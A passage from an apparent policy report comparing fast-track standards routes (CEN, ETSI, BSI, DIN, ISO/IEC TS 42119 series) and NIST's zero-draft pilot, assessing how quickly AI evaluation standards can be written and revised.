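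The committee publishes an EAS when it considers the text safe, stable and "good enough". It can then publish improved versions until it either turns the document into an EN through the ordinary procedure or withdraws it. The committee must review the EAS at least every three years. An EAS must not conflict with an EN, but national members do not have to adopt the EAS. Translations must not delay publication.

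This procedure looks well suited to practical advice on testing. A committee could publish a first version of guidance on how many attempts to allow a model, see how laboratories respond, and issue a second version without waiting for a full standard. It is unclear whether the committee would meet often enough to do this, since a shorter voting period does not reduce the time members spend debating a draft before the vote.

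KAN's main procedural objection is that an EAS has no public enquiry. The working group must seek consensus but does not have to reach it, and KAN fears that a document could pass with little support or with few members voting. It argues that an enquiry reveals technical and practical problems before publication, and that comments on a later revision are no substitute.

For AI testing, this objection seems strongest where people rely on the first version immediately. If a laboratory tries a draft method and finds that two testers count failed runs differently, the next version can correct the mistake with little harm done. But once a customer has written the method into a contract, the same mistake may decide which supplier wins. KAN also opposes giving an EAS the legal effect of a harmonised standard, which CEN and CENELEC have proposed. In October 2026 the European Commission separately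 proposed letting interim documents support claims of conformity, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

### ETSI

Companies, universities and public bodies can join ETSI directly for an annual fee, and their staff can take part in technical committees without being nominated by a country. Each committee drafts and approves its own Technical Specifications and Technical Reports without a vote by national bodies. ETSI's TS 104 223, on security requirements for AI, took this route and later led to a European Standard.

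ETSI members can also set up an industry specification group for a narrower subject. The group approves its own Group Specifications and Group Reports, and non-members may take part if they sign an agreement. An AI developer that wanted a common test quickly might find such a group easier than a CEN committee, because it could send its own engineers and would not have to persuade national delegations.

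ETSI's European Standards still go to the national bodies. In August 2026, ETSI sent 17 draft cybersecurity standards for public enquiry to 41 organisations, including the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. ETSI can therefore publish some types of document on the approval of a committee of its members, but must consult national bodies before publishing others. Both carry the ETSI logo, so readers have to check the document type to tell which process was used.

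### British and German documents

The British Standards Institution (BSI) also publishes a document called a PAS, but its process differs from ISO's. A sponsor, such as a company, trade association or government department, commissions the PAS and pays BSI to manage the work. BSI assembles a steering group from interested organisations, invites public comments on the draft and decides whether to publish it. The sponsor chooses the subject and strongly influences the timetable, but cannot dictate the text.

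BSI also publishes Flex documents, which likewise usually have sponsors. BSI issues these in numbered versions and invites comments on each one. An advisory group uses the comments and early experience to prepare the next version. This process would suit a test method that needed frequent corrections. A developer that claimed to follow a Flex document would have to state which version it used, since two versions might lead to different scores.

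In Germany, DIN offers the DIN SPEC. A temporary consortium pays for the work, publishes a business plan and invites others to join. The members then write and approve the document without needing the full consensus that DIN requires for a German standard. DIN checks that the text does not conflict with existing standards. The procedure is close to that of a CWA, but one national body manages it.

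| Document | Who may take part | Who usually pays | Who approves | Public comment on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA | Any organisation that registers | Proposer, sometimes with participation fees | Registered participants | Optional |
| CEN TS | Experts sent by national members | National members and experts' employers | National members | Through national consultation |
| EAS (plan of March 2026) | Experts sent by national members | National members and experts' employers | Technical committee | None |
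| ETSI TS or TR | ETSI members | Members, through fees and staff time | Technical committee | Not required |
| ETSI group document | ETSI members and outside signatories | Participants | Industry specification group | Not required |
| BSI PAS | Steering group chosen by BSI | Sponsor | BSI, after work by the steering group | Yes |
| BSI Flex | Advisory group chosen by BSI | Usually a sponsor | BSI, after work by the advisory group | Yes, for each version |
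| DIN SPEC | Organisations that join the consortium | Consortium | Consortium, after DIN's checks | Optional |

### What such documents contain on AI testing

BSI's PAS 1881 requires an organisation that operates or trials automated vehicles to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. The organisation must explain why its tests are sufficient for the particular vehicle and place. This kind of requirement can outlast any single test because it specifies what the organisation must justify and leaves the choice of tests open.

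DIN SPEC 92001-2 sets quality requirements for the robustness of AI systems. It distinguishes robustness to deliberately manipulated inputs from robustness to inputs degraded by noise or changed conditions. Testing an image classifier only on blurred photographs would therefore cover only the second kind. The document dates from 2020, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

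ETSI's TR 104 066, *Security Testing of AI*, describes methods for finding security weaknesses in AI components. It also addresses the problem of deciding whether a system has failed when testers do not know the correct output in advance, as is often the case when evaluating language models. As a Technical Report, it contains no requirements.

All three deal with whether an AI system works safely or resists attack. None gives a procedure for testing whether a frontier model could help somebody break into a company's network or make a weapon. A model could be robust against manipulated inputs and still have these capabilities, so a laboratory could not use a good result under DIN SPEC 92001-2 to rule them out.

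## How long have these documents taken, and what became of them?

SC 42's documents on testing AI have taken much longer than the few months that the routes described so far can take on paper. Its general specification on the subject is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*. It came out on 3 November 2025, 44 months after the committee registered the project, even though a TS skips the worldwide enquiry vote.

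### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

TS 42119-2 is part of a planned series on testing AI systems and their components. SC 42 writes the series with SC 7, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software and systems engineering, through a joint working group.

The project's history is hard to follow because its document number changed. ISO/IEC registered it as TS 29119-11 on 21 February 2022. The catalogue of the Spanish standards body UNE lists ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* under project number 84127, which ISO now uses for TS 42119-2. The abstract also stayed the same, word for word, until at least August 2025, so this is clearly one project. It probably began slightly earlier as proposal TS 12831, ISO/IEC's *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Testing for AI Systems*, which has the same abstract and dates from 7 January 2022.

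The working group had a nearly final draft by 14 April 2025, and editors finished tidying it on 26 May. The P-members voted from 9 June to 4 August. ISO/IEC moved the text to the publication stage the next day and published it three months later.

The table gives the dates for the four parts, from the catalogues of ISO, its national members and document sellers.

| Document | Subject | Registered | Latest known stage | Months since registration |
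|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | 21 February 2022 | Published 3 November 2025 | 44 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | 10 November 2022 | Second final draft, August 2026 | 45 so far |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | 15 April 2025 | Approved project, August 2026 | 16 so far |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative text systems | 12 September 2025 | Approved project, July 2026 | 10 so far |

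Part 3 describes ways to check whether an AI system meets its specification and suits its purpose, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC originally registered it as TS 17847. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), the first final draft, appeared in July 2025, but by 30 October ISO/IEC had referred it back to the committee. A lost vote or a technical comment that the committee accepted could explain this, since either would require another ballot. In August 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the second version as a draft. By then, Part 3 had taken longer than Part 2.

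ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to give "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The guidance is to cover choosing what to attack, planning and carrying out the attack, and reporting the findings. The project was still at the first step of the preparatory stage in August 2026.

Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers systems that produce text in response to written prompts. The proposal ballot had closed by June 2025, and the project began that September. SC 42 was to discuss Part 8 at its April 2026 meeting, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from Singapore's enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, and its partners. They call Part 8 the first international standard of its kind, although the project is for a TS, not a full standard. By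 June 2026, ISO/IEC had reported that a working group had prepared a draft.

If Parts 7 and 8 take as long as Part 2, they will appear around December 2028 and May 2029. They may well be quicker under the new 36-month limit. Part 2 would have exceeded that limit, because voting began more than 39 months after registration.

### What TS 42119-2 covers

TS 42119-2 explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI. Its 34 pages contain requirements and guidance. Testers following its risk-based approach first identify what could go wrong with a system, then choose tests to match.

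Suppose a bank uses a model to detect fraudulent payments. Criminals change their habits, so a model trained on last year's payments gradually misses more fraud. TS 42119-2 calls this concept drift. The bank's testers would list it as a risk and decide whether to test the data, the model or the whole payment system. They would then choose test design techniques and coverage measures, and record the work using the document templates in the 29119 series. An annex contains an example risk assessment.

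TS 42119-2 could help a bank that tests its software well but has little experience with AI. It would be much less help to a government institute that wanted to know whether a frontier model could break into a company's network. The institute could use it to plan and document its work, but none of the headings in ISO/IEC's contents list concerns dangerous capabilities, agents, harnesses or safeguards. One heading covers testing "knowledge engineering systems", a much older kind of AI that includes programs built from rules supplied by human experts.

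Many of the definitions come from a vocabulary that ISO and IEC published in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, nine months after the project's registration. ISO and IEC later drafted an amendment to add generative AI terms to the vocabulary (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2025). Voting on the amendment ended on 17 November 2025, two weeks after TS 42119-2 came out, so the drafters of TS 42119-2 could not have relied on approved versions of these terms.

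The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* identifies the same gap. It describes Parts 2 and 3 as high-level guidance for any type of AI system, with nothing specific on assessing generative text systems. It also describes current assessment methods as fragmented and inconsistent, and reports that model developers are among those asking for standardisation.

Part 8 should therefore come closer to frontier evaluation, but it also has limits. It is meant to set out what an assessment should address, without giving figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Its red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, not others such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Its title restricts it to text-to-text systems, so it may also include little about agents that operate a computer.

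### Documents that became full standards

ISO has turned fast-track documents into full standards in other fields. The closest example to AI testing is PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO published on 10 January 2019. It deals with dangers that arise when a vehicle system works as designed but the design or the sensors are not good enough. For example, an automatic brake might fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun even though nothing in the car is broken.

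ISO replaced the PAS with a full standard on 30 June 2022, almost 42 months later and four months after the scheduled date. It withdrew the PAS the same day, so carmakers always had one current document. The PAS was mainly for emergency systems and driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the usual scale of driving automation. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers levels 1 to 5 and also deals with keeping vehicles safe once they are in operation.

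This conversion was successful, because manufacturers could use the PAS for three and a half years while the committee worked on a broader text. It is less clear whether the PAS sped up the full standard, since ISO might have finished sooner if the committee had worked on only one document. ISO marked the full standard for revision in October 2025, and the new version was still only a working draft in July 2026.

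ISO published PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, on 13 December 2024 and marked it for revision 14 months later. It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in safety-related vehicle systems. The committee first planned to replace it with further PASs, including the two proposed in February 2026. ISO abandoned both proposals and has since registered projects on the same subjects without "PAS" in their numbers, which normally means they will become full standards. One will define the vocabulary for the series, and the other will set general requirements that do not depend on a particular AI technology. Later parts can then cover specific methods.

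SC 42 is converting one of its own documents on measurement, TS 4213, into a standard. ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), sets out how to measure a model's performance at classification, such as sorting emails into spam and legitimate messages. It appeared on 13 October 2022, and its replacement was at the enquiry stage in June 2026. The draft also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation.

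| Quicker document | Published | Full standard | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 21448 | January 2019 | Published June 2022 | Almost 42 months |
| ISO/TR 21506 | 2018 | Published November 2024 | 6 to 7 years |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | October 2022 | At enquiry, June 2026 | 44 months so far |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | First two parts registered | Not yet known |

TR 21506, on project management, shows that even a Technical Report can lead to a full standard. The committee took at least six years to produce the ten-page standard. ETSI's TS 104 223 became EN 304 223.

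A few cases cannot show how often conversion happens. Successful conversions are easy to find because catalogues link the old document to its replacement, while a specification that simply expired attracts little attention. Calculating a fair conversion rate would require counting every TS and PAS from a given period, including those that nobody used.

The measures in TS 4213 were also fairly settled before the committee began. A spam filter's error rate means much the same today as it did in 2022. A TS on testing AI agents might need so many changes after a few years that the committee would have to write a new document instead of converting it.

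### How old the text is when people use it

A document starts to age before it is published. Suppose that a text freezes d months before publication, meaning that nobody can change its technical content after that point, and that a new edition replaces it every R months. On the day of publication, the content is already d months old. Just before the next edition appears, it is d + R months old. If people use the document evenly over this period, its average age in use is

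d + R/2.

For TS 42119-2, d was about five months, counting from the draft of 26 May 2025. For PAS 8800, d appears to have been about four months, counting from the draft of 6 August 2024. R is harder to estimate because the committees have not yet revised either document. If every review led promptly to a new edition, R for a TS would be 36 months at CEN and CENELEC and 60 months at ISO and IEC, based on their review limits.

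The table applies the formula to three schedules. The last column assumes the four-month doubling of task length mentioned earlier.

| Schedule | d | R | Average age | Greatest age | Doublings at average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year revision | 5 months | 60 months | 35 months | 65 months | 8.75 |
| Three-year revision | 5 months | 36 months | 23 months | 41 months | 5.75 |
| Yearly revision | 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 14 months | 2 |

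If a document were revised every three years, the typical user would be testing models that could handle tasks about 54 times as long as models could when the text was finalized. Yearly revision would reduce that to four times as long.

Frequent revision matters more here than quick publication. If a committee kept the three-year cycle but cut d from five months to two, the average age would fall only from 23 months to 20. If it kept d at five months and revised the document every year, the average age would fall to 11 months.

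These figures are probably too optimistic. The formula treats the text as fully up to date when it freezes, but some definitions in TS 42119-2 were already about three years old by then. Committees also miss their dates, and most users would not switch to a new edition on the day it appeared, especially if a contract named the old one.

However, growth in capability is only a proxy for change in evaluation methods, so a doubling in the length of tasks a model can do does not make half of a testing document obsolete.

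A better comparison is how long each part of the text stays useful. Suppose a committee had written a TS naming a test that was new when the text froze and lasted 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. With d = 5 and R = 36, the test would be useful for the first nine months after publication and out of date for the other 27, or three-quarters of the document's life. With d = 2 and R = 12, it would last just until the next edition. A requirement to report the number of runs would remain useful under either schedule.

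### Where the time goes

Voting took up very little of the 44 months that TS 42119-2 needed.

| Period | Length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Registration to the draft of 14 April 2025 | Almost 38 months | 85% |
| Editing and preparation for the ballot | 8 weeks | 4% |
| Vote | 8 weeks | 4% |
| End of vote to publication | 13 weeks | 7% |

If ISO and IEC had abolished the final vote, TS 42119-2 might have been published in September 2025 instead of November. The 38 months before the vote may have included formal rounds of comment, but even two rounds at the maximum 16 weeks each would account for only about seven of those months. Most of the time must have been spent on writing, waiting and argument, though it is unclear from the dates how much was spent on each.

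Immature science seems unlikely to fully explain why the working group took more than three years to produce a draft of TS 42119-2 ready for a vote. The document builds on a finished series of software testing standards, and SC 7 had already published a 52-page report on testing AI in November 2020. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) describes the difficulties and gives guidelines on test methods, environments and scenarios. The working group therefore had plenty of material before it started, and it left the most disputed kinds of frontier testing for other documents.

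Part of the delay may come from the way committees work. The experts do not work for ISO or IEC, and many fit drafting around another job. SC 42 holds a full meeting only twice a year. EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the April 2026 meeting. A committee can make decisions by correspondence between meetings, but a disagreement that people would rather settle in person could easily add six months.

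Coordination takes time as well. TS 42119-2 needed the agreement of two subcommittees. The proposal for Part 8 lists more than a dozen other documents that Part 8 must use, complement or avoid contradicting. One of them, Part 7, is unfinished. If its definition of red teaming changes, Part 8 may need revision too.

Part 3 is the clearest case in which disagreement may have contributed to delay, because the committee had to deal with its final draft a second time. For Part 8, the unsettled science probably matters more. Its proposers want consistent and reproducible assessments, but they chose not to specify even a minimum number of prompts. That choice may help the experts agree sooner but make the assessments less reproducible.

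Publication can be much faster when a finished text already exists. The industry consortium OASIS had written a specification that defines a common format for security advisories, which warn users about weaknesses in software. ISO and IEC adopted it through the old PAS transposition procedure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) became a full standard on 21 February 2025, more than ten months before its due date. SC 42 could save as much time only if someone outside the committee had already written a testing method that most of its members could accept.

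## What has NIST's zero drafts experiment shown?

ISO and IEC could adopt the OASIS specification quickly because somebody outside the committee had already written it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is trying to supply ready-made texts for AI. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it prepares from public input and then proposes to a standards body. By the end of July 2026 it had published one, on documenting AI datasets and models. The other, on testing AI, was still an outline, and no fuller version seems to have appeared since.

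### Two problems and four steps

People who work with AI standards repeatedly told NIST that they need the standards urgently and that the standards need kinds of expertise that committees usually lack. NIST considers these two problems especially hard to solve together. A small group of experienced drafters can finish sooner, but it may include nobody who knows how psychologists check that an exam measures what it is supposed to. If the group invites more people, it has more opinions to reconcile.

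NIST's answer is to collect the opinions before a committee starts work. The process has four steps:

1. NIST proposes topics, asks the public which ones matter most, and chooses.
2. It publishes an outline of a possible standard.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body through the ordinary channels.

Anyone can comment before the final step. NIST accepts marked-up copies, letters and bullet points, and outside organisations can host listening sessions. Commenting is much easier than joining SC 42, which requires a nomination and time for meetings. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by Dunietz, the leader of NIST's AI standards group, also lists a working group on standards coordination and NIST's AI consortium as sources of input.

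The consortium is less open than the public comment rounds. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations can apply but individuals cannot, and members normally sign a research agreement. NIST also asks members to submit draft opinion articles for clearance, which might deter an organisation that wants to criticise the work in public.

The process could save time because NIST does not need consensus to finish a draft. If two commenters disagree, its staff can choose between them. NIST accepts that the drafts "ultimately will be NIST proposals". For TS 42119-2, the working group took almost 38 of the 44 months to reach a nearly final draft, so giving a committee a good text at the start makes sense. But if the group spent most of those months arguing rather than writing, a committee might have the same arguments about NIST's text.

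### The timetable so far

NIST proposed four topics and took up two: documentation, and "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV), its collective name for ways of checking an AI system. It did not take up the other two, a map of terms for the parts of AI systems and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content.

| Date | Documentation | TEVV |
|---|---|---|
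| March 2025 | Pilot announced | Pilot announced |
| July 2025 | | Outline published |
| September 2025 | Extended outline published | Comments due on the outline |
| March 2026 | NIST drafting the text | NIST drafting the text |
| July 2026 | First public draft | Still an outline |
| September 2026 | Comments due on the draft | |

The documentation draft took about 16 months from the pilot's launch. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, confirms that it was the pilot's first document. Comments were due by 16 September 2026. NIST described the next revision as "possibly final", so the text needed at least one more revision before submission.

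The TEVV draft is taking longer. Akin's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the outline to 29 July 2025, and the comment period closed on 12 September. NIST was still working on the text of both drafts in March 2026, according to its slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). The consortium may have contributed to the delay. In July 2026 NIST was still preparing a consortium task group for the TEVV draft and expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

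NIST published other drafts on evaluation in the meantime. On 7 August 2026 it announced *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft framework separate from the pilot. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. NIST's AI centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), also issued draft guidance on benchmarks, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) contains the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users. A zero draft may be harder to write than these drafts because it has to fit ISO and IEC definitions and existing standards, but NIST has not given this as the reason for the delay.

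### What the TEVV outline proposes

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) sets out five clauses and two appendices. Clause 1 limits the standard to a general framework for any sector and type of AI system. Clause 2 will list the ISO documents the standard relies on, and Clause 3 will define the main terms, including validity and reliability. In ordinary scientific use, a valid test measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable test gives consistent results when repeated.

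Clause 4 explains how the terms relate to each other. "Evaluation" is the broadest and covers any documented way of judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method among several. For the bank in the previous section that buys a model to detect fraud:

- The supplier verifies the model by checking it against the specification that the bank wrote.
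- The bank validates the model by checking that it meets the bank's actual needs, which the specification may have described badly.
- Either of them can test the model by scoring it on a fixed set of past payments.
- The bank can also evaluate the model without a test, for example by interviewing the staff who investigate its alerts.

A supplier that doesn't know how a bank will use its model cannot validate the model alone. The bank knows the use but may be unable to inspect the model or its training data.

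Much of Clause 4 concerns the limits of evaluation. Large models are too complex for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Testing each part and then the connections between parts, as engineers often do with complicated products, works poorly for AI because a model can affect the rest of a system in unexpected ways and people may use the system differently once it is in service. Many results are therefore probabilities and can go out of date.

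NIST also describes a trade-off between reliability and validity. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether users are satisfied with a chatbot. Counting how often users end a conversation early is easy to repeat, but people also leave when they have found their answer. A survey may measure satisfaction more directly, but its results depend more on the wording and on who replies. In the outline, NIST favors neither method and asks evaluators to explain their choices and report what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how far they apply elsewhere.

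Under Clause 5, the organisation has to set objectives for the evaluation with the people concerned, turn those objectives into things it can measure, and give the assessors enough money, support and independence. For instance, an organisation checking whether its AI system is secure would get a misleading answer if it examined only the model and not the servers and software around it.

The first appendix will contain worked examples. The second will list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses, though NIST says the list will be incomplete.

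### Why the outline leaves out specific methods

NIST considers most AI evaluation methods too unsettled to prescribe because the field is developing so rapidly. It makes an exception for supervised machine learning, where models learn from labelled examples and testers already have well-established methods.

This seems to conflict with the March 2026 slides, in which NIST lists "TEVV methods/metrics" among the subjects that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. NIST places datasets for testing in a lower category, for subjects that need more scientific work. The slides may refer only to mature methods, such as the classification measures in TS 4213. If so, the label "ready" would mislead someone who wants to test an AI agent.

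The omission has at least kept the outline from becoming outdated, because it contains no benchmark that could become obsolete. NIST published it in the same month that Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, which models had saturated by September 2026. The outline's advice on validity and uncertainty was still as sound then as when it was published.

The drawback is that two careful laboratories could follow the framework and reach different results. Suppose both want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. Both define the objective, justify their simulated networks and report the uncertainty, but one gives the model ten attempts at each task and the other gives it one. Their success rates might differ greatly. The framework would help explain why, but it would not specify how many attempts to allow.

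### The documentation draft

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) set out NIST's draft AI 300-1 in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. They use "shall" and "should" as ISO and IEC do, so that a committee can take over the text more easily. Because the US government is publishing the draft, they also stress that "shall" has no regulatory force and that using the document is voluntary.

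Most of the advice uses "should". Developers should record information throughout a project instead of leaving it to the end, share the work between several people, and ask readers what they need. The requirements are mostly in two templates, one for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight main fields:

| Field | Status in the basic template |
|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Required |
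| Intended use | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional |
| Design | Optional |
| Training | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended |

A developer could therefore identify its model precisely, publish no test results, and truthfully claim to conform to the basic template. If it did include results, it would have to put them in the evaluation field or refer to them there, so a customer comparing many models would know where to look. But conformity would be much better evidence that the developer had organised its information properly than of how much it had disclosed.

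The draft allows stricter rules through profiles, which extend a template for a particular use. A profile can add fields and make optional fields compulsory, but it cannot weaken or contradict the template. For example, a profile for medical data would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images might not. The draft includes default profiles for datasets and models. The dataset profile requires an account of what a dataset contains and how its makers built it. If the dataset has a defined intended use, the profile also requires information on the dataset's quality and suitability.

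Anybody can write a profile. The laboratories and developers with the reporting protocol described earlier could turn it into a profile for model evaluations that requires reports to include the harness, the number of runs, the interval and the state of the safeguards. They could then change the profile without waiting for a committee to revise the template. But a developer could also write an undemanding profile for its own use. The draft requires a claim of conformity to state whether it refers to the basic template or to a particular profile, so a customer would have to know which profiles are demanding enough to be useful.

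### The exclusion of whole systems

AI 300-1 defines a model as its architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training). It excludes the rest of the AI system, such as a separate program that screens a chatbot's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they consider the documentation of whole systems less mature, with too little literature for a standard to build on. They also found no principled way to include some of the components around a model without including them all.

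This boundary is awkward for AI evaluation because a result often depends on those components. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses. The model template has room for both scores and a description of each harness, but the basic version does not require a developer to publish either. Safeguards can also affect results. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack when a screening program is running may help when it isn't, so a customer needs to know whether the developer tested the model with the program on or off.

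NIST's caution is still understandable, because a model may work inside thousands of products and its developer may know little about most of them. A template for whole systems would also have to specify who documents which part. But excluding whole systems shows how a zero draft can progress quickly by postponing the harder subject.

### From NIST to SC 42

NIST plans to submit both drafts to INCITS/AI, the private sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI may then propose them as SC 42 projects. If it does, SC 42 will hold its usual proposal ballot, and any draft it accepts will go through the ordinary consensus process. Experts can change any part of a draft during that process, whereas under the adoption process the committee has to accept or reject a text as it stands.

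NIST loses control of the text once it submits a draft. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects "to contribute heavily" but will be one of many participants in both committees. It does not expect to maintain the text after submission. Future revisions would follow the ISO and IEC timetable, even if NIST could have updated its own document within months.

The people who commented may also lose their influence. A university researcher might persuade NIST to include a rule on reporting uncertainty, only for the SC 42 working group to remove it later. To defend the rule, the researcher would need a place in the group or the support of a national body. NIST may still consider late comments on documentation when it prepares its own contributions to the committee, but it has not committed to doing so, and other countries may disagree with it anyway. The process could therefore let more people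 shape the first draft while the same group decides on the final one.

How other countries will receive the drafts is uncertain. In the March slides, NIST describes its aim as making the US "preeminent" in AI standards and countering the growing influence of US adversaries. Some national bodies might be wary of a draft with this purpose, even if its contents are sound. The TEVV draft may also compete with TS 42119-2, another general document on testing AI, which appeared about three months after the outline. NIST wants its framework to complement the ISO and IEC testing documents, and it contributes to the 42119 series, so it should at least know where the TEVV draft and TS 42119-2 overlap.

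### What commenters asked for

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, supported the TEVV outline's decision not to prescribe methods. It mainly asked for more measurement science. For example, it wanted Clause 4 to cover "test–retest reliability", which is whether a repeated test gives a similar result. It also wanted the standard to treat benchmark contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data) and saturation as threats to validity, and it asked for criteria for retiring saturated benchmarks. Such criteria would have been useful for FrontierMath Tier 4, and they could stay useful for longer than any particular benchmark.

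Hugging Face also objected that TEVV is only one approach to evaluation, alongside benchmarking, safety evaluations and studies of real-world effects. This seems partly a dispute about words, since NIST defines evaluation broadly enough to include all of these. Hugging Face made a more substantial request when it asked for accepted thresholds for validity and reliability. To set these for every kind of evaluation, NIST would have to make the sort of detailed choices that Hugging Face had praised it for leaving out.

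The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also wanted more specific content. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) asked NIST to move adversarial testing from an appendix into the core of the standard and to add more on AI agents, monitoring after release, a common scale for the severity of problems, and checks on where a model came from. These requests are reasonable, but each would add another subject SC 42 would have to agree on. SC 42 also has a separate project on red teaming already, so covering adversarial testing in detail could duplicate that work.

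The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, criticised the documentation outline for excluding whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by a civil society project. The group argued that many of the most important risks come from the way components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it wanted NIST to acknowledge system documentation and make it a focus of future work.

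NIST does not appear to have published a reply to each comment. AI 300-1 keeps the exclusion but explains why, leaves whole systems to "future work", and asks reviewers how NIST could widen the scope. That meets part of the group's request. The remaining disagreement is whether a few research frameworks provide enough experience for a standard. NIST plans for another consortium task group to produce templates for documenting AI systems and TEVV, so the subject may come up again.

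An SC 42 committee would have to respond to every comment from a national body on its draft. NIST has promised only to consider comments, and for the documentation draft that promise covers only comments that arrive by the deadline. This lets NIST work faster, but commenters have to compare the outline with the draft to find out whether NIST accepted their points.

### What the pilot can show before a committee accepts a draft

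ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) describes two aims for the pilot, to widen participation and to help standards bodies reach consensus faster. More than a year later, Dunietz still presented both as open questions. The pilot has shown that NIST can turn public input into a detailed draft in about 16 months, though the subject was fairly mature and the draft left out the hardest part.

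Whether the process saves time overall depends on how much drafting it spares the committee. Let N be the number of months NIST spends before submission, C the months a committee would need to prepare a draft for voting by itself, and Z the months it needs when it starts from a zero draft. The process is faster only if

N + Z < C.

If NIST submitted the documentation draft in January 2027, N would be 22 months, counted from the launch of the pilot. If C is roughly 38 months, the time TS 42119-2 took, SC 42 would have to prepare the text for voting in less than 16 months. This comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because the 22 months include setting up the pilot and choosing topics. If N is counted from the extended outline of September 2025 instead, it is 16 months, and the committee would have up to 22 months. TS 42119-2 also covers a different subject, so 38 months may be too high or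 too low for documentation.

Even if zero drafts saved no time overall, they might leave the committee's experts with less drafting to do, and developers can already try the templates. Amironesei and Dunietz invite organisations to test them and report what they learn. A template that had worked in several companies would give SC 42 better evidence than an untested one, but NIST has not yet published results from any such trials.

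There is also little evidence so far that participation has widened. Hugging Face, the Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy and Technology all have policy staff, as does TechNet (2025), a technology industry group that also commented on the TEVV outline. All four could probably have influenced a standard without the pilot. NIST would have a stronger case if it could show that small laboratories, social scientists or people affected by AI had changed the text, and that some of them later joined the committee.

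The first useful test of speed will be the SC 42 proposal ballot, because enough countries must both support the project and provide experts for it. After that, anyone will be able to compare the zero draft with the committee's later versions. If the experts rewrite most of the text, NIST will have saved them little work. If they keep most of it and finish quickly, the process will look promising, though a single success on documentation would be weak evidence that it would work for evaluation methods. Quick agreement on the TEVV framework would be more relevant, but countries could agree on its terms and procedures and still disagree about how many attempts to give a model.

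## Can guidance from outside the standards bodies do the job?

NIST gives up control of a zero draft when it submits the text to a standards committee. It also publishes its own guidance on AI evaluation, which does not need a committee's approval. Private testing companies and networks of governments also publish their own. This guidance offers much of the practical advice on running tests that TS 42119-2 and the TEVV outline leave out.

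### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST's AI centre released the first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft describes preliminary best practices for tests in which software gives a model a series of tasks and scores the results. The advice is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

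The draft divides the work into three parts. A city council choosing a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit might apply them like this:

1. **Objectives and benchmarks.** The council writes down what it wants to know and how it will use the answer, then looks for a benchmark that measures it. A general knowledge test would be a poor choice, even if every developer publishes a score on it.
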